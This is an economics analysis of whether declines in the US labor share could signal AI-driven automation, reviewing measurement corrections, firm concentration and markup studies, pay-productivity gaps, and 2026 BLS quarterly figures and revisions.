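Here Y is value added, WL is pay, K is the measured capital stock and R is the annual cost of using one unit of capital, mainly interest and depreciation. For example, if interest is 4 percent and depreciation is 6 percent, a capital stock of 300 costs 30 a year. If value added is 100 and pay is 56, the remaining 14 is factorless income.

There are three ways to account for the 14:

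- *Profit.* Companies charge more than their costs, including the cost of capital.
- *Missing capital.* Companies own another 140 of capital that statisticians don't measure, such as brands and ways of organizing work.
- *A higher cost of capital.* Investors demand more than bond interest rates suggest, so R is really 14.7 percent.

Karabarbounis and Neiman doubt that profit is the full explanation. Profits calculated this way rise whenever interest rates fall, and they were higher in the 1960s and 1970s than in recent years. Missing capital could plausibly explain recent decades, but before 1970 it would have had to equal nearly 60 percent of the entire capital stock. They find a higher cost of capital the most promising explanation, though they can't say why it would have differed from bond rates as their calculations require.

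A fall in the labor share means something different under each of these explanations, though the share itself is the same. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model that then earns $1 billion every year. Statisticians value the model at roughly what it cost, so most of its earnings would be factorless income. An economist couldn't tell from the national figures whether the company owned extraordinarily productive capital or had few competitors.

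### Production taxes and tariffs

Sales tax goes to neither the seller's workers nor its owners, but the usual denominator of the labor share includes it, along with property taxes and tariffs. A rise in any of these taxes can therefore look like a rise in capital's share.

Owners don't keep all the income that employees don't receive, because some of it goes to production taxes and depreciation. The Tax Foundation, a US think tank, calculates that production taxes account for 7 cents of every dollar of US income and depreciation for nearly 17 cents. Employees received 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, but their share would be about 65 percent if the denominator excluded both.

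Suppose a government raises tariff revenue by 1 percent of output, and companies pass the entire cost on to their customers. If pay was 56 out of a total income of 100, it is now 56 out of 101. The labor share falls from 56 to 55.4 percent, even though workers and owners divide the rest of the income as before.

Bridgman found that removing production taxes made a negligible difference to the US labor share trend up to 2011 but eliminated the decline in Sweden. Recent tariff increases have made the correction more important in the United States. Joel Prakken's *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026) removes production taxes from the private nonfarm business figures and finds no decline in the labor share between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026.

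Prakken expects AI agents to lower the labor share eventually, but his result suggests that tariffs caused some of the recent fall. The BLS share fell from about 54.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 53.7 percent in early 2026. Production taxes would have had to grow by about 0.9 percent of output, or roughly $220 billion a year, to explain the whole fall. That is a lot, but not impossible after a large tariff increase.

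The BLS share fell by another point in the following two quarters, and taxes are a much less likely explanation for that drop. Production taxes would have had to rise by a further $450 billion a year within six months to account for it.

The BLS's first estimates for the second quarter of 2026 don't point clearly to automation either. The labor share fell because the price of output rose much faster than pay per unit of output. At annual rates, the price rose 7.0 percent, pay per unit rose 1.3 percent, and productivity grew only 1.4 percent. All other income per unit of output rose at an annual rate of 14 percent, but this category combines profit, interest, depreciation and production taxes, so it doesn't show who gained.

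### The corrections compared

The effects on the past decline can't be added together, because they apply to different series and partly overlap. For example, Koh and colleagues found that the gap between the gross and net trends comes entirely from counting intangibles as investment.

| Correction | Effect on the past US decline | Possible bias in an AI investment boom |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract depreciation | Corporate share falls by 6% instead of 9%, 1975–2011 (Bridgman) | Gross share falls as customers pay for short-lived chips; net share rises if the chips earn nothing |
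| Leave out housing | Economy-wide share falls by 4.5 points instead of 6.5, 1946–2022 (Karabarbounis); owner-occupied homes are already outside the BLS series | Little direct effect, but rising rents could look like automation in economy-wide measures |
| Treat software and R&D as expenses | Removes the economy-wide decline, 1947–2017, but not the fall in the 2000s (Koh and colleagues) | Without this correction, model training that uses much computing and few people lowers the share before AI replaces workers elsewhere |
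| Assign AI fees to the industries that use the AI | No estimate | Without this correction, the labor share looks too high among AI users and too low among AI sellers; the national figure changes little |
| Separate out factorless income | None, but it affects the explanation of the decline | Earnings from undervalued AI models look like profit from weak competition |
| Remove production taxes | Negligible for 1975–2011 (Bridgman); no decline from late 2022 to early 2026 (Haver Analytics) | Without this correction, higher tariffs lower the share and look like an effect of AI |

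## Does concentration among firms give a clearer signal?

Data on individual firms show where the labor share fell, but they don't give a clearer signal of transformative AI. Between 1982 and 2012, most of the fall in US manufacturing's labor share happened because production shifted to firms that pay a small part of their income to workers. The typical firm's labor share barely changed. Automation produces this pattern if large firms adopt it first, even though the pattern looks like the effect of a few dominant companies. AI that small firms can also afford might even reduce concentration, the share of an industry's sales that goes to its largest firms.

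### A fall without a change in any firm

The labor share of an economy is an average of its firms' labor shares, weighted by value added:

S = Σ ω_i S_i

where S_i is the labor share of firm i and ω_i is the fraction of total value added that it produces.

Suppose a workshop pays its workers 70 percent of its value added and a factory pays 40 percent. If each produces half the total, the labor share is 55 percent. Customers then switch to the factory until it produces 80 of every 100:

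0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40 = 46 percent

The labor share has fallen by 9 points, although neither business has changed how it divides its income.

To separate such shifts from changes inside firms, economists rewrite the sum as

S = S̄ + Σ (ω_i − ω̄)(S_i − S̄)

The bars mark simple averages, which count a small firm as much as a large one. The second term is negative when large firms have low labor shares. In the example, the simple average stays at 55 percent while the second term goes from 0 to −9, so the formula attributes the whole fall to the shift between businesses.

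### Superstar firms

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, applied this method to the US Economic Census, a survey of business establishments that the government conducts every five years. They covered 1982 to 2012 and six sectors with about 80 percent of US jobs. Only the manufacturing data include each firm's value added:

| Change in manufacturing's labor share, 1982–2012, in points | Payroll only | Payroll and benefits |
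|---|---|---|
| Simple average of surviving firms | −2.9 | −0.2 |
| Shift among surviving firms | −13.2 | −18.7 |
| Firms closing | −5.1 | −5.5 |
| Firms opening | +5.2 | +5.9 |
| Total | −16.1 | −18.5 |

Firms that close tend to have high labor shares, so their closing lowers the aggregate labor share. New firms also start with high labor shares, which roughly cancels this out.

For the other five sectors, the census data only allow a cruder measure, the ratio of payroll to sales. In all five, the shift among surviving firms lowered this ratio, while its simple average rose.

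To explain the pattern, Autor and colleagues start from a formula for a single firm:

labor share = α / m

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1 percent more labor, and m is the markup, the firm's price divided by its cost of producing one more unit. If α is 0.66, a firm's labor share is 60 percent with a markup of 1.1 and 44 percent with a markup of 1.5.

The most productive firms in an industry, which Autor and colleagues call superstars, have low costs and can charge high markups. If online shopping or foreign trade makes it easier for customers to find the best offer, these firms gain sales. Tougher competition forces each firm to lower its markup somewhat, but the labor share can still fall because more of the sales go to firms with high markups. So concentration can rise without competition weakening. Autor and colleagues doubt that weaker antitrust enforcement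 was the main cause, because productivity grew faster in the industries that became more concentrated. Europe shows similar trends, even though its authorities have been tougher on large firms.

Concentration itself is only loosely related to the fall in the labor share. When the four largest firms' share of sales in a manufacturing industry rose by an extra 10 points over five years, payroll's share of value added typically fell by an extra 1.5 points. But the average rise in concentration was only 1 point every five years, which would correspond to a fall of about 0.9 points over thirty years, out of the 16 points in the table. The relationship disappeared when concentration was measured by employees instead of sales, because many dominant firms sell a great deal with few workers.

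### Rising stars

The formula can give the same result even when automation inside a business started the fall in labor share. Suppose the workshop and the factory both start with a labor share of 55 percent. The factory then automates, which cuts its labor share to 40 percent, and grows until it produces 80 percent of their combined output. The workshop loses customers faster than it can cut staff, so its labor share rises to 70 percent. The total labor share is again 46 percent and the simple average is again 55, so under the formula the whole fall again counts as a shift between businesses, with no change inside them.

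Kehrig and Vincent (2020), in *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline*, separated the two cases by following individual plants. Manufacturing's labor share fell from 61 percent in 1967 to 41 percent in 2012, while the median plant's share rose by more than 3 points. By 2012, half of all value added came from plants with labor shares below 32 percent, though employment had shifted toward such plants much less.

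They then looked at plants that stayed open throughout the period. Hubmer and Restrepo (2023), in *Not a Typical Firm*, give the results for 1982 to 2012:

| What happened | Effect on the labor share, in points |
|---|---|
| Plants that were already large changed their labor shares | −4.3 |
| Plants that already had low labor shares changed in size | +4.7 |
| Plants grew while their labor shares fell, or shrank while they rose | −23.2 |

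Established low-share plants didn't take over the market. Almost the entire decline in the labor share came from plants whose own labor shares fell as they grew. These plants produced only about a twelfth of manufacturing value added, but the labor share fell by a similar amount in the full sample.

Almost 60 percent of the plants with labor shares in the lowest fifth of their industry had left that group five years later, so Kehrig and Vincent compare them to "shooting stars". These plants also charged higher prices than their competitors, whereas a plant with better machines should be able to charge less. Kehrig and Vincent conclude that changes in demand, such as a brand suddenly becoming popular, played a large part in the low labor shares.

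These cycles in plants' labor shares are evidence against a simple automation explanation, since a factory doesn't usually remove its robots after five years. But Hubmer and Restrepo found that plants go through similar cycles in a model where the overall labor share is constant, so we can't tell from the cycles what caused the long decline.

### Measuring markups

A firm's labor share could fall from 60 to 44 percent because its markup rose from 1.1 to 1.5, or because automation lowered α from 0.66 to 0.48. To tell market power from automation, economists have to measure either the markup or α separately.

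*The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020), the best-known study of markups, uses the accounts of US listed companies from 1955 to 2016. It estimates that the average markup rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. The median didn't change, so the increase came from firms at the top and from sales shifting towards them. Average profits rose from about 1 to 8 percent of sales, which suggests that the higher markups did more than cover higher overheads.

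If technology had stayed the same, a rise in markups from 1.21 to 1.61 would have cut the labor share by a quarter, for example from 62 to 47 percent. Hubmer and Restrepo put the actual fall at 7 percentage points, from 62 percent in the 1980s to 55 percent in 2012. Either something else pushed the labor share up a great deal, or the markup estimate is too high.

Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment also titled *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, argue that that estimate is too high. They found that the original code left out 27 percent of the available observations, mostly because companies hadn't reported one type of overhead separately. The original article didn't mention this restriction, and the calculation didn't need the missing item. With those observations restored and financial firms excluded, the average markup rose only from just under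 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016. By the same arithmetic, that rise would lower the labor share by little more than 2 percentage points.

Financial firms were excluded because the data count interest income as sales but usually leave interest payments out of costs. That accounting gave the mortgage company Fannie Mae a markup of 2,130 percent in 2016.

De Loecker and colleagues replied that a few pharmaceutical companies with unusual data had produced the new result. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole pharmaceutical industry and found much the same result. Their case is stronger, though their data still show, as the original study found, that sales shifted towards firms with high markups and that the highest markups rose. But markups within existing firms fell on average, which is hard to reconcile with a general weakening of competition.

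The wider debate about market power continues. *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power* (Miller, 2024) reviews long-run studies of particular industries and finds that they point to technology rather than weak antitrust enforcement. Baker and Scott Morton dispute this reading. They had argued earlier that studies with very different methods all point to growing market power.

How economists average markups also matters. Suppose two firms have equal sales, an α of 0.6, and markups of 1 and 3. Their labor shares are 60 and 20 percent, which average 40 percent. A 40 percent labor share implies a markup of 1.5, but the simple average of the two markups is 2. A few very high markups therefore raise the simple average by more than the fall in the labor share would imply.

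### How automation can look like market power

De Loecker and colleagues calculated each firm's markup as

markup = θ × sales / variable costs

Variable costs are the direct costs of production, including many wages, and θ is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1 percent more of the inputs these costs cover. θ doesn't appear in company accounts, so economists have to estimate it.

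Suppose a firm has sales of 100, variable costs of 70 and a θ of 0.85, so its markup is 1.21. It then replaces some workers with machines. Machines count as capital, so variable costs fall to 60. If an economist still uses a θ of 0.85, the markup appears to rise to 1.42. But the firm's output now depends less on variable inputs, so its θ has fallen too. If its true θ is now about 0.73, its markup is still 1.21, and the apparent rise in market power comes from automation.

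The original study let θ differ between years and sectors. Hubmer and Restrepo also let it differ between large and small firms in the same sector. They found that the largest listed manufacturers had come to rely much more on capital. A 1 percent increase in capital raised these firms' output by 0.11 percent in the 1960s and 1970s and by 0.31 percent after 2000. Outside manufacturing, the figure for the largest firms rose only from 0.09 to 0.17.

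With these estimates, markups explain none of the fall in manufacturing's labor share between 1980 and 2012. In other sectors, the shift towards firms with high markups lowered the labor share by about 6 percent, but falling markups within firms offset part of that decline.

De Loecker and Eeckhout argue in *The Macroeconomics of Market Power* that elasticities like θ haven't risen, and that markups rose mainly because sales moved between firms and variable costs shrank relative to revenue. That answers the objection that rising elasticities inflated the markups. But automation would make θ fall, so the absence of a rise doesn't rule out automation at the largest firms.

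### Large firms automate first

Automating a task often has a fixed cost, such as designing software and reorganizing work around it. If that cost is $1 million and automation saves 5 percent of payroll, a firm with an annual payroll of $20 million recovers the cost in one year, while a firm with a $2 million payroll needs ten.

Hubmer and Restrepo built a model around this difference. When machines get cheaper, large firms automate more tasks, their labor shares fall, and lower costs help them grow. Smaller firms keep the same division of work between people and machines, so cheaper machines raise their labor shares. The same thing happens in the task model when machines get better at tasks they already do. The total labor share then falls while the typical firm's rises, as in the census data.

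To see how much automation could explain, they modeled two changes between 1982 and 2012, one in the price of capital and one in the number of customers each firm could reach. The second represents the tougher competition that Autor and colleagues describe.

| 1982–2012 | Manufacturing | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change in labor share, in points | −19.9 | −12.7 |
| Cheaper capital alone | −20.9 | −12.2 |
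| Access to more customers alone | +0.4 | −2.2 |

In retail, access to more customers explains about 90 percent of the rise in concentration but little of the fall in the labor share. Of the sectors studied, manufacturing had the largest fall in labor share and the smallest rise in concentration, so someone using concentration to find automation would have looked in the wrong sector.

The model shows that a shift between firms is no evidence against automation. This complicates estimates such as the one from Goldman Sachs, which, as Lichtenberg reports, lists automation and the markups of superstar firms as separate causes of the labor share's decline. But the model doesn't prove that automation caused the decline, because Hubmer and Restrepo assumed that nothing else affected the labor share or concentration, and they chose the size of the two changes to match the data.

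Survey evidence supports the assumption that large firms automate first. Hubmer and Restrepo cite a US survey of 300,000 firms about their use of robots, dedicated equipment, specialized software and AI from 2016 to 2018. The largest 1 percent of firms in an industry were on average 1.7 times as likely to use these technologies as firms somewhat above the median size, and 3 times as likely to use robots.

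In every sector, firms in the survey that used automation technologies had lower labor shares than firms that didn't. This doesn't show that the technology reduced their labor shares, because large firms have lower labor shares anyway. Studies that follow firms over time are more informative. In these studies, the labor share fell at Chinese firms that adopted robots and at US firms that patented technology for replacing labor. All this evidence predates generative AI, which may have much lower fixed costs.

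### Digital capital

Leading firms may also earn high profits because they own assets that their competitors lack and accountants don't record. *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors, studies the investments firms make to get value from information technology, such as new ways of organizing work. The study estimates this "digital capital" from LinkedIn data on firms' technology workers between 1990 and 2016. By 2016, digital capital made up at least a quarter of firms' assets. It was far more concentrated than other assets, and a small group of superstar firms had accumulated a disproportionate share.

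This is an example of the missing capital that could explain factorless income. If a firm spent years building such an asset, part of its apparently high markup is a return on that investment.

Digital capital could also give earlier warning than the labor share, because it predicted a firm's productivity about three years ahead. But building it can at first raise the labor share, whereas the warning sign is a fall. Suppose a firm with a value added of 100 and a payroll of 60 adds 5 to its payroll by hiring engineers to reorganize its work around AI. Its measured labor share is then 65 percent instead of 60 until the new system raises output. If many leading firms did this at once, their labor shares would rise at the start of the shift to AI.

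### The AI companies themselves

The most striking recent evidence comes from the companies that supply AI. Law in Action's *The Brute Force of Capital* (2026) quotes the journalist Greg Ip's comparison of the chip designer Nvidia with IBM, America's most valuable company in 1985. Adjusted for inflation, Nvidia is worth nearly 20 times as much as IBM was then and makes five times the profit, with roughly a tenth as many employees. Its profit per employee is therefore about 50 times as high.

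Part of the difference comes from outsourcing, since other companies manufacture Nvidia's chips. More importantly, Nvidia's profits show that customers are spending heavily on AI, but not whether AI has replaced any of their workers.

Companies like this would have to grow enormously to explain the national figures. Suppose AI and chip companies pay workers 10 percent of their value added. Their value added would have had to grow by about 3.4 percent of nonfarm business output, or roughly $800 billion a year, to cause the whole 1.5-point fall in the BLS labor share over the past two years. Even if the entire $180 billion of AI chips sold worldwide in 2025 had been new value added in the United States, it would have lowered the labor share by only 0.3 points.

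The growth of AI companies can also make automation elsewhere look like a shift between firms. When the law firm in the earlier example paid an AI company 10 to replace employees who had earned 10, the combined labor share fell from 60 to 51 percent. The law firm's own share fell by 4.4 points. The other 4.6 points came from moving a tenth of the value added to a company with a labor share of 10 percent. Automation caused all 9 points of the decline, but the standard method would attribute about half to a shift between firms.

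### Concentration as a warning

The most complete data come from the Economic Census, but they arrive far too late to serve as a warning. The government conducts the census once every five years, and Autor and colleagues published their analysis of the 2012 census in 2020. Listed companies publish accounts every quarter, but US companies seldom report their total wage bill, and their figures combine domestic and foreign operations. In 2000, listed companies employed 29 percent of private-sector workers. Results can also depend heavily on which companies report a single item, as the dispute over markups shows.

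Rising concentration is also often a false alarm. Average concentration rose in all six sectors that Autor and colleagues studied, decades before broadly capable AI. It can rise again because of mergers, online shopping or a few popular products.

Whether concentration has risen depends on how economists define a market. Marginal Revolution's *Concentration in product markets* (2021) quotes research by Benkard, Yurukoglu and Anthony Lee Zhang, who found that concentration had fallen since 1994 in narrowly defined product markets but risen in broader sectors. They think efficient firms have been entering each other's markets. For example, two supermarket chains might each have 60 percent of sales in their home region and none in the other's. If each expands until both have 40 percent of sales in both regions, the largest chain's share in each region falls from 60 to 40 percent. But if the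 regions are the same size, the two chains' combined share of national sales rises from 60 to 80 percent.

Concentration also might not rise when transformative AI arrives. A small firm that rents AI by the month doesn't need to spend millions on its own system, so it might automate as quickly as a large one. When Hubmer and Restrepo removed the fixed cost from their model of manufacturing, the overall labor share fell about as much, but the differences between large and small firms no longer matched the historical data.

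Cheap AI could even lower the labor share within every firm while barely changing the national figure. In the earlier example, the workshop has a labor share of 70 percent, the factory has 40 percent, and the factory produces 80 percent of output. Suppose both adopt AI that lowers their labor shares by 10 points, and the workshop improves enough to win back half the market. The national labor share falls only from 46 to 45 percent, because the shift back to the workshop raises it by 9 points. Concentration also falls, so neither statistic gives much warning.

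The simple average of the two labor shares drops from 55 to 45 percent. A similar drop across many industries would differ from the 1982 to 2012 pattern, which was mainly a shift between firms, and would be better evidence of widespread automation than a rise in concentration. To detect it, economists would need up-to-date payroll and value-added figures for small firms as well as large ones.

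## What does the gap between pay and productivity add?

When economists measure pay and productivity consistently, the gap between them gives the same information as the labor share. The gap becomes a different statistic when they use consumer prices or the pay of a typical worker, but then it also reflects inequality among workers. The separate figures for pay, productivity and prices are more useful. They show that the sharp fall in the labor share in the second quarter of 2026 came mostly from a jump in prices, not in output per hour.

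### The same statistic in another form

Suppose a baker earns $30 an hour and makes 10 loaves an hour, and each loaf brings in $5 after the cost of flour. Labor costs $3 per loaf, so the labor share is 3/5, or 60 percent. In general,

labor share = (hourly pay / productivity) / output price

Productivity here means real output per hour, and hourly pay divided by productivity is unit labor cost. For small changes,

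growth in labor share = growth in hourly pay − growth in productivity − growth in output prices

With the baker's hourly pay unchanged, the labor share falls to 50 percent if a better oven raises output from 10 to 12 loaves an hour, or if output stays at 10 loaves but the bakery earns $6 on each. An hour's pay still buys six loaves' worth of output in the first case but only five in the second, and the labor share alone doesn't show this difference.

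The gap is usually the growth of real pay minus the growth of productivity. If economists adjust average pay for inflation using output prices, this gap equals the growth of the labor share, by the formula above. But they often use consumer prices, which matter more for living standards, or follow the pay of a typical worker rather than average pay, which very high earners pull up. Either choice breaks the equality.

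The August release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and pay data in the Economic Policy Institute's *The widening productivity-pay gap* show how much each choice matters:

| Growth from 2017 to the second quarter of 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Productivity, nonfarm business | 20.0% |
| Average pay, in output prices | 12.2% |
| Average pay, in consumer prices | 9.2% |
| Typical worker's pay, in consumer prices | 8.7% |

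The difference between the first two rows is the fall in the labor share, from about 56.6 to 52.9 percent. Adjusting pay for consumer prices widens the gap somewhat. Using a typical worker's pay hardly changes it, so pay inequality has added little since 2017.

The choice of price index could matter more in an AI boom. Output includes the computers and software that companies buy, while consumers spend much more on rent and food. If AI made computing far cheaper, output prices would rise more slowly than consumer prices, and the gap would widen even if the labor share stayed the same.

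### Two quarters of 2026

GDN Online reported the second quarter's record low as part of a productivity boom in which output was growing faster than wages. The components don't support that explanation:

| Change, in percent | Second quarter, annual rate | Third quarter, annual rate | Year to third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | +2.7 | +2.8 | +4.2 |
| Productivity | +1.4 | +4.9 | +2.4 |
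| Unit labor cost | +1.3 | −2.0 | +1.8 |
| Output prices | +7.0 | about −1 | about +3.4 |
| Labor share | −5.3 | about −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Hours worked | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 |

The second-quarter column uses the August estimates, which the bureau has since revised slightly. The output prices in the other two columns are calculated with the formula, and rounding could move the third-quarter figure by up to a percentage point.

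The labor share fell from 53.7 to 52.9 percent in the second quarter, a drop of about 1.4 percent, or 5.3 percent at an annual rate. Productivity growth accounts for only about 0.2 of those 0.8 percentage points. If prices had risen at their 2025 rate of 2.4 percent, the share would have fallen by less than 0.2 points.

Energy is a likely cause of the price jump. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* describes oil and gas prices as the highest in years. The United States produces a lot of both, so higher prices raise the value of its output without raising pay. Nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output also grew, at an annual rate of 43 percent in the second quarter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in September.

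The third quarter was almost the reverse. Productivity grew at its fastest rate since 2020, hours didn't change, and pay grew much more slowly than productivity, yet the labor share fell by only about 0.1 points. The formula implies that output prices fell slightly, which offset most of the pay gap's effect on the share. If prices had grown 2.4 percent, the share would have dropped to about 52.2 percent.

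A full year of data smooths out some of this noise. In the year to the third quarter, pay measured in output prices rose by only about 0.8 percent, while productivity grew by 2.4 percent, close to its long-run average. So the unusual part of the year was the weak pay growth.

### The dispute over the long-run gap

The best-known version of the gap is in *The Productivity–Pay Gap* by the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a US think tank that campaigns for higher wages. Its pay series includes benefits and covers production and nonsupervisory workers, who make up about 80 percent of the private workforce. Its productivity series covers the whole economy and subtracts depreciation. From the end of 1979 to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 96 percent and pay by 33 percent.

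EPI argues that policymakers caused the divergence by tolerating high unemployment, letting the minimum wage lag, cutting taxes on top incomes and failing to protect unions. It says the missing pay went to the salaries of highly paid employees and the profits of owners. Only the shift to profits lowers the labor share.

Critics object to how the gap is measured. *The Link Between Wages and Productivity Is Strong* (2019), a paper from the Economic Strategy Group, argues that any test of the link requires the right concepts, and that recent evidence contradicts the popular view that the link has broken. The usual alternative compares productivity with the average compensation of all workers and adjusts both for output prices. An employer deciding whether to hire someone compares that person's cost with the value of what they produce, so these are the natural measures for testing whether firms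 pay workers according to their productivity.

By the formula above, the gap under this alternative must equal the fall in the labor share, so it is small before 2000 and substantial afterwards. The two sides are mostly answering different questions. EPI's measure is better for judging whether ordinary workers have shared in growth, while the critics' is better for detecting a shift of income from labor to capital.

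EPI's gap would have been a poor guide to that shift. Typical pay fell behind productivity by about 1.0 percent a year between 1979 and 2000, when the BLS labor share declined only slowly. Between 2000 and 2013, when the labor share fell by about 8 points, the gap widened more slowly, by about 0.8 percent a year. Even the steep decline in the BLS labor share since 1979 could explain only about half of EPI's gap over the same period.

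### Does productivity growth still raise pay?

Pay can lag productivity for decades and still grow faster whenever productivity does. In *Productivity and Pay in the US and Canada*, Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers call this lag "divergence". They reserve "delinkage" for when faster productivity growth no longer brings faster pay growth. They found substantial divergence between typical pay and productivity in both countries, which they attribute to rising pay inequality and a falling labor share.

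EPI's own data show how pay and productivity can diverge without being delinked. From late 1979 to late 1995, productivity grew by 1.1 percent a year while typical pay fell by 0.1 percent a year. Over the next nine years, productivity growth doubled to 2.2 percent a year and pay grew by 1.2 percent a year. The gap kept widening, but pay growth had increased by about as much as productivity growth.

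Stansbury and Summers (2018), in *Productivity and Pay*, compared US pay growth with productivity growth, averaging both over three years and controlling for unemployment. Between 1973 and 2016, an extra percentage point of productivity growth went with an extra 0.7 to 1 point of growth in average and median pay. For production and nonsupervisory workers, the estimate was 0.4 to 0.7 points.

They also used the data to test whether technology had caused the divergence. If it had, they reasoned, pay should have fallen behind faster when productivity was growing faster. They found little sign of this, either in the labor share or in the ratio of average to median pay, and concluded that faster productivity growth in future would probably raise pay almost one for one.

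The Economic Policy Institute objected in its reply, *New paper on pay-productivity link does not overturn EPI findings*, that small changes to the unemployment variable substantially weaken some of the results. In the late 1990s, productivity grew quickly while unemployment was low, and low unemployment raises pay by itself. How the statistical model treats unemployment therefore affects its estimate of how much of the pay growth came from productivity.

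A larger problem for forecasting is that the data come from a period when people did most of the work. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on the study, makes this point. It accepts that past productivity growth wasn't closely tied to inequality, but argues that future growth may be different.

In the task model, better machines raise the labor share and newly automated tasks lower it, so the share may show no relationship with productivity growth even when automation is pushing it down. Finding no relationship therefore counts against the idea that all technical progress lowers the labor share, but not against automation as a cause.

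The link between pay and productivity could become much weaker, as it does in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. Their substantial scenario for 2030 implies that output per worker is about 9 percent higher than without AI, while the average wage is only 2.1 percent higher. Pay therefore rises less than a quarter as much as output per worker, and in the extreme scenario about a fifth as much. In Stansbury and Summers's estimate, average pay rose at least 0.7 times as much as productivity.

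A fall in this ratio from 0.7 or more to about 0.2 would be strong evidence of automation, but the ratio is hard to estimate quickly. Stansbury and Summers used more than 40 years of data and still got a wide range, and a few quarters of AI-driven growth would barely change their result.

### Automation, price shocks and weak labor markets

The components can help sooner, because different causes of a falling labor share tend to leave different patterns:

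| | Automation | Price shock | Weak labor market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Grows faster | Changes little | Varies, but often jumps after layoffs |
| Output | Keeps growing | Changes little at first | Weak or falling |
| Hours worked | Flat or falling | Change little at first | Fall, or stay low |
| Pay, in output prices | Lags productivity, but may rise | Falls abruptly | Grows slowly |
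| Afterwards | The labor share stays low | The share recovers if prices fall or pay catches up | The share may recover as hiring picks up |

The second quarter of 2026 fits a price shock well. The third looks more like automation, since output grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent while hours worked did not rise. But one quarter is very little evidence, and there are other explanations. Matthew Martin, an economist at Oxford Economics, gave two in Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026). Companies had invested heavily in equipment and research, and workers who changed jobs after the pandemic had become better at their new jobs over time.

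A weak labor market is especially easy to mistake for automation. In the two years after the end of 2008, EPI's productivity measure rose by 7 percent and typical pay by only 3 percent. Employers had cut jobs during the financial crisis and were getting more output from the workers who remained. Total output helps distinguish the two, because it fell during that recession, whereas automation should let it grow without extra hours of work.

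The test is harder now because output is growing while companies hire few people. In its analysis of the first quarter of 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab suggested that employers were getting more work out of their existing staff. If that is the main cause, productivity growth should slow once those workers can't do more, whereas if AI is the cause, productivity can keep growing without new hiring.

According to Indeed, total factor productivity growth slowed from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025. The company concludes that AI has so far raised output per hour through capital spending rather than greater efficiency. That doesn't rule out automation, since machines only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace raise output per hour but add little to efficiency.

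The figures differ across parts of the economy. According to the December release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, productivity at nonfinancial corporations grew by 5.0 percent in the year to the third quarter, unit labor cost fell by 0.8 percent, and profit per unit of output rose by 18.7 percent. In manufacturing, productivity fell by 0.1 percent and unit labor cost rose by 5.2 percent. One might expect this if AI were automating office work rather than factory work. But the bureau calculates corporate output from the incomes that companies generate, so the 5.0 percent isn't directly comparable with the 2.4 percent for all nonfarm business.

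Average pay can also mislead when the makeup of the workforce changes. EPI's pay index rose 5 percent in the second quarter of 2020, mainly because the pandemic put so many low-paid people out of work. If AI eliminated junior jobs first, average pay would rise even if nobody got a raise. Productivity would rise too, because fewer people would produce the same output. Pay might then seem to keep up with productivity while companies were replacing their least experienced workers.

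## How large and how fast a fall would count as evidence?

A fall of about 6 percentage points in four years, visible in several measures, would be strong evidence of broad automation by AI. A fall of 2 points in four years is roughly what the old trend would produce, and a fall of 4 points would be inconclusive. These thresholds depend on rough assumptions about how much the labor share moves for other reasons. The US share fell by about 1.8 points in the two years to the third quarter of 2026, which is faster than the trend but within the range of earlier swings.

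### How far revisions move the figures

The BLS follows its first estimate of each quarter's labor share with a second one about a month later. It revises the figures again when the Bureau of Economic Analysis updates the national accounts each September. These are the estimates published in 2026:

| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 53.8% (March) | 54.4% (May), about 54.1% (June and November) |
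| First quarter of 2026 | 54.1% (May) | 53.7% (June), about 54.1% (November) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.9% (August) | 52.8% (September), about 53.4% (November), about 53.3% (December) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% (November) | 52.7% (December) |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from published growth rates. Those for November and December assume that the nonfarm share moved like the share for the whole business sector, which differs only by including farms.

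Every first estimate in the table was a record low when it came out. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported the 54.1 percent for early 2026 as the lowest since 1947, although in March the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had published 53.8 percent for the previous quarter. By May the estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 stood at 54.4 percent, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Sethi's *Productivity* (2026). Similarly, in November the BLS described 53.0 percent as the lowest in the series, two months after its *Second Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026) had given 52.8 percent. Both descriptions were correct, because the BLS had revised the earlier figures upward in the meantime.

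That increase came mostly from new pay data. In March, the BLS estimated that hourly pay had grown at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter of 2025. By August, it had raised that estimate to 6.2 percent, probably because the Bureau of Economic Analysis had switched its pay estimate for those months to the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which covers nearly all employers. The higher third-quarter pay carried over into the fourth quarter, and this alone added about 0.4 points to the labor share.

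The revision to output mattered less. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026) cut annualized growth in current-dollar GDP from 5.1 to 4.5 percent. Lower output, the denominator of the labor share, raised the share by only about 0.1 percentage points.

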